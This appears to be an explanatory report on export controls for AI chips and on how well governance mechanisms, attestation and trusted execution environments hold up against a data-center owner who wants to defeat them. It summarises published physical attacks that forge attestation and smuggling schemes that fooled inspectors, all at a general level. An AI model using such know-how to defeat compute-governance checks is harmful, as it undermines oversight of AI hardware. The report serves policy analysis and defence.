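# Data-center custody and the owner as attacker: how safe are exported AI chips?

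## Who holds an exported AI chip, and what is it protected against?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models. Data centers install these chips by the thousand. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of the most powerful ones to China, mainly out of concern that foreign armed forces and intelligence services would use them. It has revised the restrictions several times since. The controls work mostly at the point of sale, when the exporter checks the buyer and the government grants or refuses a license. After that, much depends on custody, the day-to-day physical control of the chip and the building that houses it. To enforce its limits after delivery, a government has to rely on the hardware, the party with custody (the custodian), or visits by its own inspectors.

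An Nvidia chip bound for Saudi Arabia can involve six roles. In October 2026 Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts of computing capacity, 50 of them for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Nvidia is the chip's designer. The United States is the exporting state, even if a factory in Taiwan makes the chip, because US license requirements extend to chips made with American tools or software. Humain is the operator and therefore the custodian. The American customer is a tenant, assuming it uses the chips only over a network. Saudi Arabia is the host state, whose law governs the building and whose officials decide which foreigners may inspect it. The verifier is whoever wants proof that the operator keeps to the limits, most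 likely the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

One party can hold several of these roles. A state fund owns Humain, so the operator and the host state are hardly independent of each other. Several parties can also share a role. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a plan for the Emirati company G42 to lead a consortium with US partners for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, under an agreement between the two governments. Another company may hold legal title to the chips. Lawful possession matters more than title for a chip's security, so an operator that leases its chips counts as an owner.

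### What the exporter wants guaranteed

The exporter may want to know that the chip stays at its declared site, serves only permitted users, and operates within any limits built into it. Some of this requires a governance mechanism, which is a feature in or around a chip meant to report or limit where, how or by whom it is used. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares such mechanisms to the iPhone hardware feature that blocks unauthorized apps.

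Keeping a chip at its site requires no such mechanism if an inspector can enter and count the chips, but the inspector needs a reliable way to tell one chip from another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a determined cheat can defeat basic serial numbers. It suggests instead identifying each chip by something built into it, either a secret key or a "physical unclonable function", a kind of fingerprint that arises from tiny irregularities in manufacture.

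Where visits are rare, a chip's location can be checked remotely. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes location verification in which a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server is at most the speed of light multiplied by half the round-trip time. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Signals in real networks travel slower than light in a vacuum, so the true distance is shorter than this bound. The method can therefore show that a chip is outside China, for example, but not which building it is in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

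To restrict who uses a chip, the operator has to check its customers and close the accounts of those it may not serve, because the chip carries no information about who has rented it. A January 2026 US rule in the Federal Register on chip sales to China made it a condition that the recipient screen its remote users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued that November, requires data centers to investigate who their customers are and who ultimately controls them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this duty still applies when a chip's use later changes, even if its current holder had no part in the original sale. An operator can defeat this protection by lying about its customers, which doesn't require opening a server.

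Of the items on the exporter's list, only built-in limits require a mechanism on the chip. Under "offline licensing", the chip needs a valid license, which it uses up as it computes, and it slows down or stops when the license runs out. In one design that Ansari describes, an expired license cuts the chip to 1 percent of its performance. Another proposal restricts fast connections to a fixed group of chips, so that a buyer cannot join thousands of chips into a cluster for training a large model. A meter that counts the chip's operations would let an operator prove how much computing a training run took.

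Ansari rates physical inspection and the closing of customer accounts as deployable now, while tamper-resistant metering and hardware off-switches still need research and development. The tools available now depend on access to the building or on an honest operator, and the unfinished ones are meant to work without either. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) calls direct physical control of data centers the most straightforward method of governance, but argues for an off-switch because commercial and strategic pressure puts chips in places with little oversight.

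### Protected areas and signed statements

Many of the proposals build on two existing technologies. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine's software. Phones keep fingerprint data in a similar area that apps can't reach. Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. Some online games use a similar statement from a security module in the player's computer to keep out cheaters.

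Attestation on Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip with its own TEE, starts with secret keys that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon at the factory. At start-up, the chip checks that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, carries a valid signature. It then produces a signed report, which a TEE on a separate processor verifies. A remote verifier could use such a report to learn what software the chip runs without seeing the tenant's data.

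When attestation is used to enforce export limits, the attestation report comes from a machine held by the party suspected of breaking them. The report can be trusted only while the signing key stays secret and the circuits that produce the report remain intact. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) states that today's trusted execution environments (TEEs) depend on trusting the manufacturer and on trusting that people with physical access will not attack.

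### Three grades of tamper protection

Physical protection for the key and the circuits comes in three grades. A tamper-evident device shows traces of interference that an inspector can find, like a broken seal on a medicine bottle. A tamper-resistant device makes interference difficult and costly. A tamper-responding device erases its secrets or disables itself when it detects interference.

In practice, tamper evidence and tamper resistance differ in how much they require of the verifier. Tamper evidence requires inspections, because a broken seal has no effect until someone looks at it. CNAS considers it potentially sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally, and proposes it as the next step for exported chips, before stronger protection. Tamper resistance slows an attack and makes it more expensive. It doesn't have to be perfect, because an enclosure can still deter attackers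 if opening it is expensive enough or risks destroying the chip.

A tamper-responding chip requires the least work from the verifier, because it penalizes tampering immediately, without an inspector present. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes it as tamper evidence with built-in enforcement and estimates that it is one to five years away. The most developed proposal is probably the one in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which combines a protective enclosure with an extra "guarantee processor" that monitors the AI chip's traffic and can apply a set of rules to it. If someone breaks in, the device wipes its secrets and may blow tiny fuses that permanently disable it. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to set the rules, but the mechanism would not restrain an owner who could rewrite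 them.

Policy papers often write "tamper-proof" for the sturdier grades. It is better to read the word as an ambition.

### Outsider, tenant and owner

A protection that works against one attacker may do nothing against another, largely because attackers differ in their access to the chip. An outsider, such as a burglar or a hacker, has no right to be in the building or on the network and must first get in. A tenant is allowed to run software on the chip but never comes near it. An owner has the chip, the building and the staff. This report uses "owner-as-attacker" for the case in which the party with lawful possession tries to defeat the protections. In that case, the guards, cameras and locked cages that keep outsiders away from the chip also keep the attacker's work private.

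Commercial security features mostly protect against outsiders and tenants. CNAS observes that the designers of these features do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The CNAS report uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including an ordinary company dodging a regulation, so the word does not imply hostility between states.

An attacker's access to a chip is separate from its resources, which Ansari uses to sort attackers into commercial firms, well-funded non-state groups and nation-states. A firm may own ten thousand chips but have no laboratory able to open one, and a foreign intelligence service may have an excellent laboratory but no chip. The worst combination is an owner backed by a state's laboratories, which is also the most relevant case for export controls on China.

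### Cheating in secret and cheating in the open

Owners also differ in how much they mind being caught. Cryptographers used to work with two kinds of misbehaving party: the "semi-honest", who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, and the "malicious", who may do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell added a type in between, the "covert" adversary, which cheats only if it expects to stay undetected. They thought this type fit much of business, political and diplomatic life, where people can't be assumed to be honest but getting caught would harm them.

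Their definition gives a protocol a deterrence factor ε (epsilon) if it catches any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In their basic construction, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to check it, which gives ε = 1/2. Preparing ten copies and opening nine raises ε to 9/10. Cheating remains possible, and because the guarantee applies to each attempt, a party that cheats on only one occasion in a hundred will seldom be exposed.

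To apply this to chips, suppose that cheating is worth G to the owner, that discovery would cost it L, and that it keeps the gain after discovery, since a model trained on misused chips stays trained. Cheating is then profitable on average whenever G is greater than ε × L. If an owner stands to gain $100 million and lose $1 billion, a detection chance ε above 10 percent should deter it. But if L is less than G, even certain detection won't deter the owner. It is then an open adversary, one that no longer minds being seen to cheat. Tamper evidence and inspections can still provide information about such an owner, but only protection that physically stops the misuse can restrain it.

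A reported smuggling case fits the covert pattern, and the smuggler did not have to attack the hardware. According to CNAS, the smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors. The chips then went to China. This is diversion, which means moving a chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid.

### Four custody arrangements

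Aumann and Lindell could build detection of cheating into the protocol itself. But in a data center, someone has to physically enter the building, so the chance of catching a cheat depends on who controls the chip and who controls the entrance.

| Case | Custody arrangement | Who can touch the chip | Who can admit an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exporter's own soil | Staff of an operator subject to the exporter's law | The exporting state, which can compel entry if the operator refuses |
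| 2 | Trusted foreign operator | Staff of a vetted operator; the host state, if it seizes the site | The operator, provided the host state lets foreign officials in |
| 3 | Untrusted operator in a cooperative state | Staff of an operator that may be the attacker | The host state, which can compel entry against the operator's wishes |
| 4 | Operator and state both hostile | The operator's staff and the state's own engineers | Only the adversary |

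In case 1, the chip never leaves, and foreign customers rent access to it. Vetting schemes are meant to produce case 2. One example is the scheme in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which covers foreign data centers. A company's nationality can also substitute for vetting. The agency's November 2026 rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries where the risk of diversion is higher, but it exempts US-headquartered companies there that meet reporting conditions.

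The Malaysian smuggling case comes closest to case 3, although a host state's willingness to help does little good if nobody checks again after the first visit. Washington tries to keep host states willing through the same November rule, under which countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. The sales to China under the January 2026 rule are close to case 4, and the recipient is responsible for screening remote users. International inspectors would also face the problem in the last row. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and is the usual model for such proposals, works with the consent of the states it inspects, as Ansari points out.

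Real sites do not always fit one row. Case 3 barely applies where the state owns the operator, as with Humain, because the state would have to act against its own company. Such a site is in case 2 while relations are good and could move straight to case 4 if they broke down. Conditions around a site can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to chips. By September 2026 the Emirates were revising the plan for the Abu Dhabi campus after the Iran war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

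## Why might a chip in an audited data center be safer than a game console?

A game console is the most familiar example of a device whose maker wants to restrict its lawful owner. Sony designs the PlayStation 5 to block pirated games and unauthorized software, but the secrets that this protection depends on are stored in the console that the customer takes home. In November 2021 a hacking group called Fail0verflow claimed to have obtained the console's root keys, which would let it decrypt the firmware. In *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* (2021), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier doubted that anyone can build a hack-proof computer, "especially when the system is physically in the hands of the hackers". He and a colleague, Adam Shostack, had described the problem in 1999 in writing about smart cards, which can hold secrets that the cardholder must not learn.

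Sony has sold tens of millions of consoles into private homes and can't inspect any of them, which makes them hard to secure however good their built-in protections are. Those protections have to stop the owner without any outside help. An owner can spend months attacking a console, wreck it and buy another. An owner who succeeds can publish the method, which puts every console of the same model at risk.

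AI chips sit in more conspicuous places than game consoles do. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together in a building with a heavy power supply and cooling. The operator is usually an identifiable firm with supply contracts, and perhaps an export license, to lose. Extra chips are also hard to hide at such a site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing a data center's power draw with what its declared chips should need, which would help expose undeclared ones.

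An exporting government worried about large training runs can also tolerate a few misused chips, whereas one hobbyist with a working method can undermine a console's protection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. If altering each chip takes physical work, an operator needs staff, space and time to alter that many, in a building that inspectors might visit.

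An identifiable owner also makes checks possible that no console maker could impose. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes one in which the verifier picks serial numbers at random and the operator has to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. A late or missing chip prompts an investigation. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centers already replace faulty chips. One US supercomputing center with 1,056 Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year, or roughly five. They rate both this check and on-site inspection as highly effective, but would reserve on-site visits for high-risk exports because of the cost.

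### Weaker hardware where inspectors can visit

The January 2024 CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers bases its plan on whether inspectors can reach the chips. It matches the protection to three settings, which it calls minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. Inspectors' visits and stronger hardware can substitute for each other.

The plan has three stages. Chip companies would first use firmware updates to add an early version of an operating license, tied to the terms of the export license. CNAS presents this as an extra precaution for chips already bound for places with a high risk of diversion. The second stage is tamper evidence, paired with occasional visits. In the third, later generations of chips would move toward full "tamper-proofing", making visits less important.

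The Commerce Department would vary export license terms by destination according to the chip's security features, and officials would rely on a mechanism in a hostile setting only after it had worked in easier ones. The government would also pay outsiders to look for flaws, perhaps starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of existing AI chips. The plan still needs a record of who owns each chip, and inspections wherever the hardware's security depends on them.

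CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years of technical effort to develop the missing hardware security. Counted from publication, that means completion between July 2025 and January 2028. But the estimate assumes that chip companies commit engineers to the work, and it gives little indication of when they would start.

### What companies have built since 2024

Most of the visible progress has been in locating chips. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. It can also check a chip's integrity cryptographically, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence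 Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nothing in Nvidia's announcement suggests that the tool would stop a diverted chip from working.

Avellar and Grunewald also report a rudimentary H100 prototype of a check that times a chip's replies. They say Nvidia's own version will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is well above the estimate Ansari cites but still modest for a large chipmaker. The method works only once an operator has installed and connected the chip, so it can't detect a diversion from a truck or a warehouse.

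Progress on physical protection looks slower. In November 2024, developers demonstrated an early prototype of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), the enclosure with its own guarantee processor. That month, two funders of AI safety work, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, gave about $4 million to flexHEG projects. A later essay on the LessWrong forum, *can hardware save us from software*, reported that the device was not ready for deployment and that no flexHEG projects were active. The off-switch in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is a design on paper. The case for custody depends most on tamper evidence, which seems to have attracted less commercial effort than location checks.

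Congress may require less than the CNAS plan does. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips within a year of enactment. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic on-site audits count as such a mechanism. So the department could apply the law through visits alone, with no change to the chip. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

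The dispute in Washington has mostly concerned tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. Even if Foster is right, verifying a chip's location doesn't necessarily show that nobody has opened it.

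### Renting instead of selling

Another way to keep a foreign customer from opening a chip is not to hand it over. Egan and Heim argued for this in RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), after President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. They thought the arrangement gave up leverage, because a sold chip goes into a data center whose users are unknown. They proposed that American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft buy the chips, keep them and rent out the computing power.

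A cloud provider could cut off a customer at any time. Each rental renewal would be a chance to renegotiate, while a buyer of chips replaces them only every three or four years. American firms would also earn money twice, from selling the chip to the cloud company and from renting it out.

For hardware security, the main effect of keeping a chip in an audited data center is that the foreign user becomes a tenant instead of an owner. A tenant can still look for software flaws but can't probe the chip or replace its parts. The closest equivalent for consoles is cloud gaming, where the player receives a video stream and has no machine to break open.

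The tenant still gets the computing power, which is what matters for many export limits. A customer that trains a model on rented chips can keep the model after the provider closes the account. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted organizations that want to get around limits on physical exports. The Remote Access Security Act would bring such rentals under export law, and a revised version had passed the House by May 2026 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Renting therefore shifts much of the concern from whether customers can open a chip to whether the provider knows who they are.

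Safety also depends on who has custody of the chips. Egan and Heim had American cloud companies in mind. If a neocloud in Southeast Asia rents chips to the same Chinese customer, the exporter has to trust a foreign custodian as well as the customer's stated identity.

### Five premises

The inspection plan and the rental plan draw on five premises. The table below shows whether each premise holds for a console and for the four custody arrangements. The answers are judgments about typical cases.

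| Premise | Game console | Exporter's own soil | Trusted foreign operator | Untrusted operator, cooperative state | Operator and state both hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is not the custodian | No | Yes, for foreign customers who rent | Only where the operator rents the chips out | Doubtful | Usually not |
| The custodian has no interest in cheating | No | Mostly | Yes, if the vetting was sound | No | No |
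| Inspectors can get in | No | Yes | Yes, if the host state agrees | Yes, if the host state insists | Only on the adversary's terms |
| Tampering leaves traces | Perhaps, but nobody looks | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven, and state laboratories may hide them |
| Getting caught is costly | Slightly | Yes | Yes | Only if the operator has much to lose | Often not |

Two of these premises concern motive. If the user is someone else and the custodian gains nothing by cheating, nobody with physical access wants to attack the chip, so its tamper resistance hardly matters. An American cloud company with foreign tenants mostly fits this description, though it has a commercial reason not to look too closely at a paying customer. An AI company that trains models in its own data center is both user and custodian, so it would benefit directly from removing a limit.

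If the owner has a motive to cheat, the argument that the data center is safer depends on deterrence, which requires all three of the other premises. In the earlier comparison, the owner benefits on average from cheating when the gain G exceeds ε × L, where ε is the chance of detection and L is the owner's loss if caught. The chance of detection is the chance that inspectors examine an altered chip times the chance that they then notice the alteration. If those chances are one in two and one in five, ε is only 10 percent. If the alteration leaves no trace and inspectors have no other way to find it, ε is zero however often they visit.

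Inspectors who enter a data center may still be shown the wrong machines. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme required no tampering with chips. It used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet and test whether the equipment works.

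Whether tampering leaves traces depends mostly on the chip's design, so a friendlier host state does little to help. Seals and the video cameras that many data centers already have would help, but inspections can only be so thorough, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the check for tampering easy "if we have good tamper-evident chips to begin with", but little of this hardware seems to exist.

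There is better evidence that getting caught hurts firms, at least those that want to keep buying chips. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia cut the list and sent out field inspectors after pressure from Washington. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips.

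The threat to stop sales is weak against a shell company, which its owners can abandon after one shipment. It is also weak against a country that expects no further chips, so a near-total ban leaves a hostile state with less to lose from being caught.

A console fails nearly all of these tests. Its user has custody of it and may well want to play games without paying, nobody inspects it, and the most likely penalty for tampering is a ban from online play. An exported chip can be in almost the same position if a hostile operator in a hostile state owns it.

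### The skeptics' reply

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) compared on-chip governance to digital rights management (DRM), the locks that stop buyers from copying films and games. In Rohlf's view the mechanism "will be in the hands of an adversary", who can extract the firmware and search it for flaws. A state can also try to steal the source code from the designers. Rohlf argues that physical attacks are usually not insurmountable for a state that can acquire many of the devices. None of this depends on the building, and an owner who attacks the chips has as much privacy in a data center as at home.

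CNAS cites the iPhone's Secure Enclave, the part of the phone that protects its secrets, as an encouraging precedent. Rohlf accepts that it has largely resisted attack, but expects anyone trying to defeat export controls to invest far more than people do in unlocking iPhones. An AI chip may therefore need better protection than a console, because a state could be paying for the attack.

Much then depends on how much more work an attack takes as the number of chips grows. If every chip shares a software flaw, an attacker who finds it can use it on all of them with little extra work. If the attacker must instead extract a unique key from each chip in a laboratory, unlocking 10,000 chips takes far more work. Rohlf thinks a mechanism must require this chip-by-chip work, and be implemented almost perfectly, to have lasting value. It would also have to be on every sufficiently powerful chip, since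 an adversary would otherwise use the ones without it.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* in effect tries to meet the demand about cost. It proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each of which would stop an essential function unless it had recently received a valid license. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, then repeat the work on the next chip, so physical attacks would stay expensive on every chip. The main version stores only a public key, so it contains no secret for the owner to extract. Ten thousand blocks would take up roughly 0.5 percent of an H100's area. A logical flaw common to all the blocks could still defeat them, so the paper suggests mixing several designs on one chip.

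The two sides also disagree about how well security flaws can be patched. CNAS proposes a security module that would block a chip from running without up-to-date firmware, forcing owners to install fixes. Rohlf doubts that patching will be so straightforward on a machine the adversary holds. An owner who has already bypassed the module does not need to install the update, so forced updates help mainly against flaws the owner has not yet exploited.

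Rohlf's critique is most convincing for an adversary who doesn't try to hide the tampering. The comparison with DRM fits a covert adversary less well, because console hackers don't face inspections. An operator with a valuable supply contract may leave a breakable chip alone because it can't be sure of hiding the damage from an inspector. But this deterrent works only against attacks that cause damage. Someone who exploits a firmware flaw may leave every seal intact, and an inspector who checks only the enclosure would then pass the chip.

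## What do existing chip security features assume about the data center operator?

Attestation, which Nvidia's recent data-center chips already support, can in principle catch the software changes that a seal misses. But Nvidia, Intel and AMD built the feature for cloud customers who don't want the cloud company to read their data. Their designs assume an operator that may misuse its software but won't attack its own hardware.

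### What the server processor promises

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and often run many of them on one server. The program that runs them, the hypervisor, can normally read all of their memory, and so can any employee who controls it. AMD and Intel sell server processors with TEEs that lock the hypervisor out of a "confidential virtual machine". AMD's current version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's equivalent is TDX.

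*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, describes three guarantees. The first is confidentiality. A security processor on the AMD chip creates a separate key for each virtual machine, and the chip uses that key to encrypt the machine's data before writing it to memory. The hypervisor never holds the key. The second is integrity. The hardware detects if the hypervisor swaps, moves or replays the encrypted data. The third is attestation. The security processor takes a fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine starts with, and signs it with a key derived from fuses that AMD sets at the factory. A remote verifier can check the signature against AMD's certificates.

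An exporting government could require the operator to run a monitoring program in a confidential virtual machine, where the operator's hypervisor could not read the program or alter it undetected. The verifier would have to know in advance which fingerprints belong to acceptable software, because a fingerprint identifies a program but does not show that it behaves well. The verifier would also have to trust AMD's firmware. Researchers have combined several firmware flaws to extract the secret behind the signing keys on first-generation SEV-SNP processors, which made forged reports possible.

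SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee that the virtual machine keeps running, since the operator controls the power. The operator can therefore stop the monitoring program at any time. The silence would alert a verifier, which may be enough to deter a covert adversary, but the AI chips would still work.

### How the AI chip depends on the processor

Nvidia introduced a matching feature, Confidential Computing, with the H100. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the feature needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor next to the AI chip.

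*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how a confidential virtual machine connects to an AI chip. The operator switches the chip into confidential mode and resets it, and the chip's firmware wipes its memory. The hypervisor then assigns the chip to the virtual machine. Nvidia's driver inside that machine establishes a secret key with the chip, and the two encrypt whatever passes between them. Next, the virtual machine sends the chip a random number and requests a signed report that includes it, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The signature traces back to the key in the chip's fuses. A verification service run by Nvidia checks the signature, looks for revoked certificates and compares the firmware with known good versions. The virtual machine starts using the chip for its work only after these checks.

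The operator chooses whether to switch the mode on. With the mode off, the chip runs normally but without these protections. An exporter that relies on attestation needs a way to make the owner use the mode, such as a license that the chip must renew.

The slowdown from confidential computing gives the operator only a modest reason to refuse it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared runs with and without the protection on an Intel server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Running trained models was about 1 to 3 percent slower with well-configured software, and 30 to 40 percent slower in some poor configurations. Training is the use that worries exporters most, and on all eight chips it was 10 to 13 percent slower because the chips have to encrypt the large amounts of data they exchange.

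The AI chip's dependence on the processor also creates a weak point. The confidential virtual machine holds the code and data before they reach the AI chip, and it can configure the chip. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the AI chip's protection. They list several published flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX. Nvidia's part of the system is harder to check because much of its firmware and software is closed. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to work out much of the H100's design from patents and the traffic between the chip and its drivers.

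### One company in two roles

A cloud company usually runs the hypervisor and also owns the building. The SEV-SNP primer says the design trusts such a company "in its physical-host role while explicitly distrusting it in its hypervisor-operator role". The design must therefore withstand an employee who attacks through software, but it guarantees no protection if the same employee attaches equipment to the running server.

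This split has a practical reason. Asad and colleagues note that invasive physical attacks require possession of the machine and specialized equipment, and that stopping them would require a much more expensive defense. They leave that defense, in practice guards, locks and cameras, to whoever hosts the hardware. An owner who attacks the chips would therefore also be in charge of protecting them.

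Memory encryption covers some physical attacks, such as reading data from removed memory modules. The exclusion of physical attacks applies mainly to tampering with a running machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attestation report contains no evidence about whether the machine's location prevents such tampering.

Nvidia's stated goals go further. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper published in August, includes protection against "basic physical attacks" but excludes "sophisticated" ones. The basic category covers interposers, which are devices inserted into a connection to observe or change its traffic. The paper names two such connections, one between the processor and the AI chip and the other between the processor and its memory.

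Nvidia's chip encrypts its side of the link to the processor, but Intel or AMD protects the processor's memory. Both companies exclude interposers from the attacks this protection is designed to stop. Nvidia had therefore set a goal it couldn't meet without them, and two months later researchers demonstrated this gap in protection.

### The attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that use interposers on server memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM, by Jesse De Meulemeester and colleagues, both broke SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors. SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Within weeks, TEE.fail, from the same team as WireTap, extended that work to DDR5, the current type of server memory (The Hacker News, 2025).

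Intel's public reply to TEE.fail, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) also report a successful attack on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, including a recent feature that hides encrypted data from the hypervisor.

All three attacks require physical access to the machine. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which an owner already has. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, partly because the researchers bought it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of setup at about $170,000. Rezabek and colleagues give the same upper limit for Battering RAM. An exporter can't count on the price of equipment to deter even a small company.

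The most serious result for export limits is that attestation can be forged. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. The key let them sign reports for virtual machines that had no protection. They also presented the attestation of an Nvidia chip in another computer as their own, and passed Nvidia's check while running AI workloads unprotected. They did this through the Intel processor, without having to open the Nvidia chip.

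If an exporter allows a chip to run only approved software and relies on attestation to confirm it, an owner with a stolen key could report approved software while the chip ran something else. The number of servers one key could fake reports for depends on what the verifier checks. If it accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, the key from a single compromised server might work for many others. If it keeps a list of declared machines and expects a report from each, the owner has to attack them one by one. An operator with 10,000 AI chips in eight-chip servers has 1,250 servers, so a list would restore some of the machine-by-machine work that Rohlf considers essential. Attacking each machine would still cost much less than taking a chip apart in a laboratory.

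### Out of scope

Intel replied that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. Asad and colleagues argue that the attacks confirm the designers were right to leave physical attacks out of the threat model.

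Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, takes the opposite view, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He has a point about how people use these products. Chuang and colleagues found services that had adopted TEEs specifically so that their users wouldn't have to trust the operator. One was BuilderNet, a system on the Ethereum blockchain that handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a malicious BuilderNet operator could profit at other users' expense without being detected.

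Some descriptions of the technology encourage this use. Asad and Grunseid, writing at the company that produced the primer and in the same month, include "someone with physical access" among the people whom confidential computing keeps out. The primer, which shares an author with their work, treats invasive attacks by the host as out of scope. Asad and Grunseid add that they measured only speed and assumed the security. Nvidia's current documentation describes an arrangement for rented servers in which the infrastructure owner "remains outside the runtime trust boundary". A reader could easily take that to cover an owner with an interposer.

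The dispute over what TEEs are for matters little for export limits. Intel and AMD have said publicly that they don't defend against physical attacks of this kind, and the owner of an exported chip is in the best position to carry one out.

A repair is probably some years away. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no update could change the memory encryption of its current processors. The weakness arose when Intel moved its TEE from personal computers to servers. The earlier version used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version protects up to a terabyte. Combining the stronger encryption with the larger capacity will take a new hardware design and more research, according to Chuang and colleagues. AMD's current firmware checks the memory modules for one form of manipulation at start-up and includes the result in the attestation report.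 AMD added this check in response to BadRAM, an earlier attack, and it doesn't address TEE.fail. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

### Proving where the machine is

If the hardware can't withstand an attacker with physical access, a verifier can instead ask for proof that the machine is kept where attackers can't reach it. Chuang and colleagues report that users of TEEs have begun to move toward this approach since the attacks. Several blockchain projects are adopting such checks, because anyone can join their networks with a machine at home.

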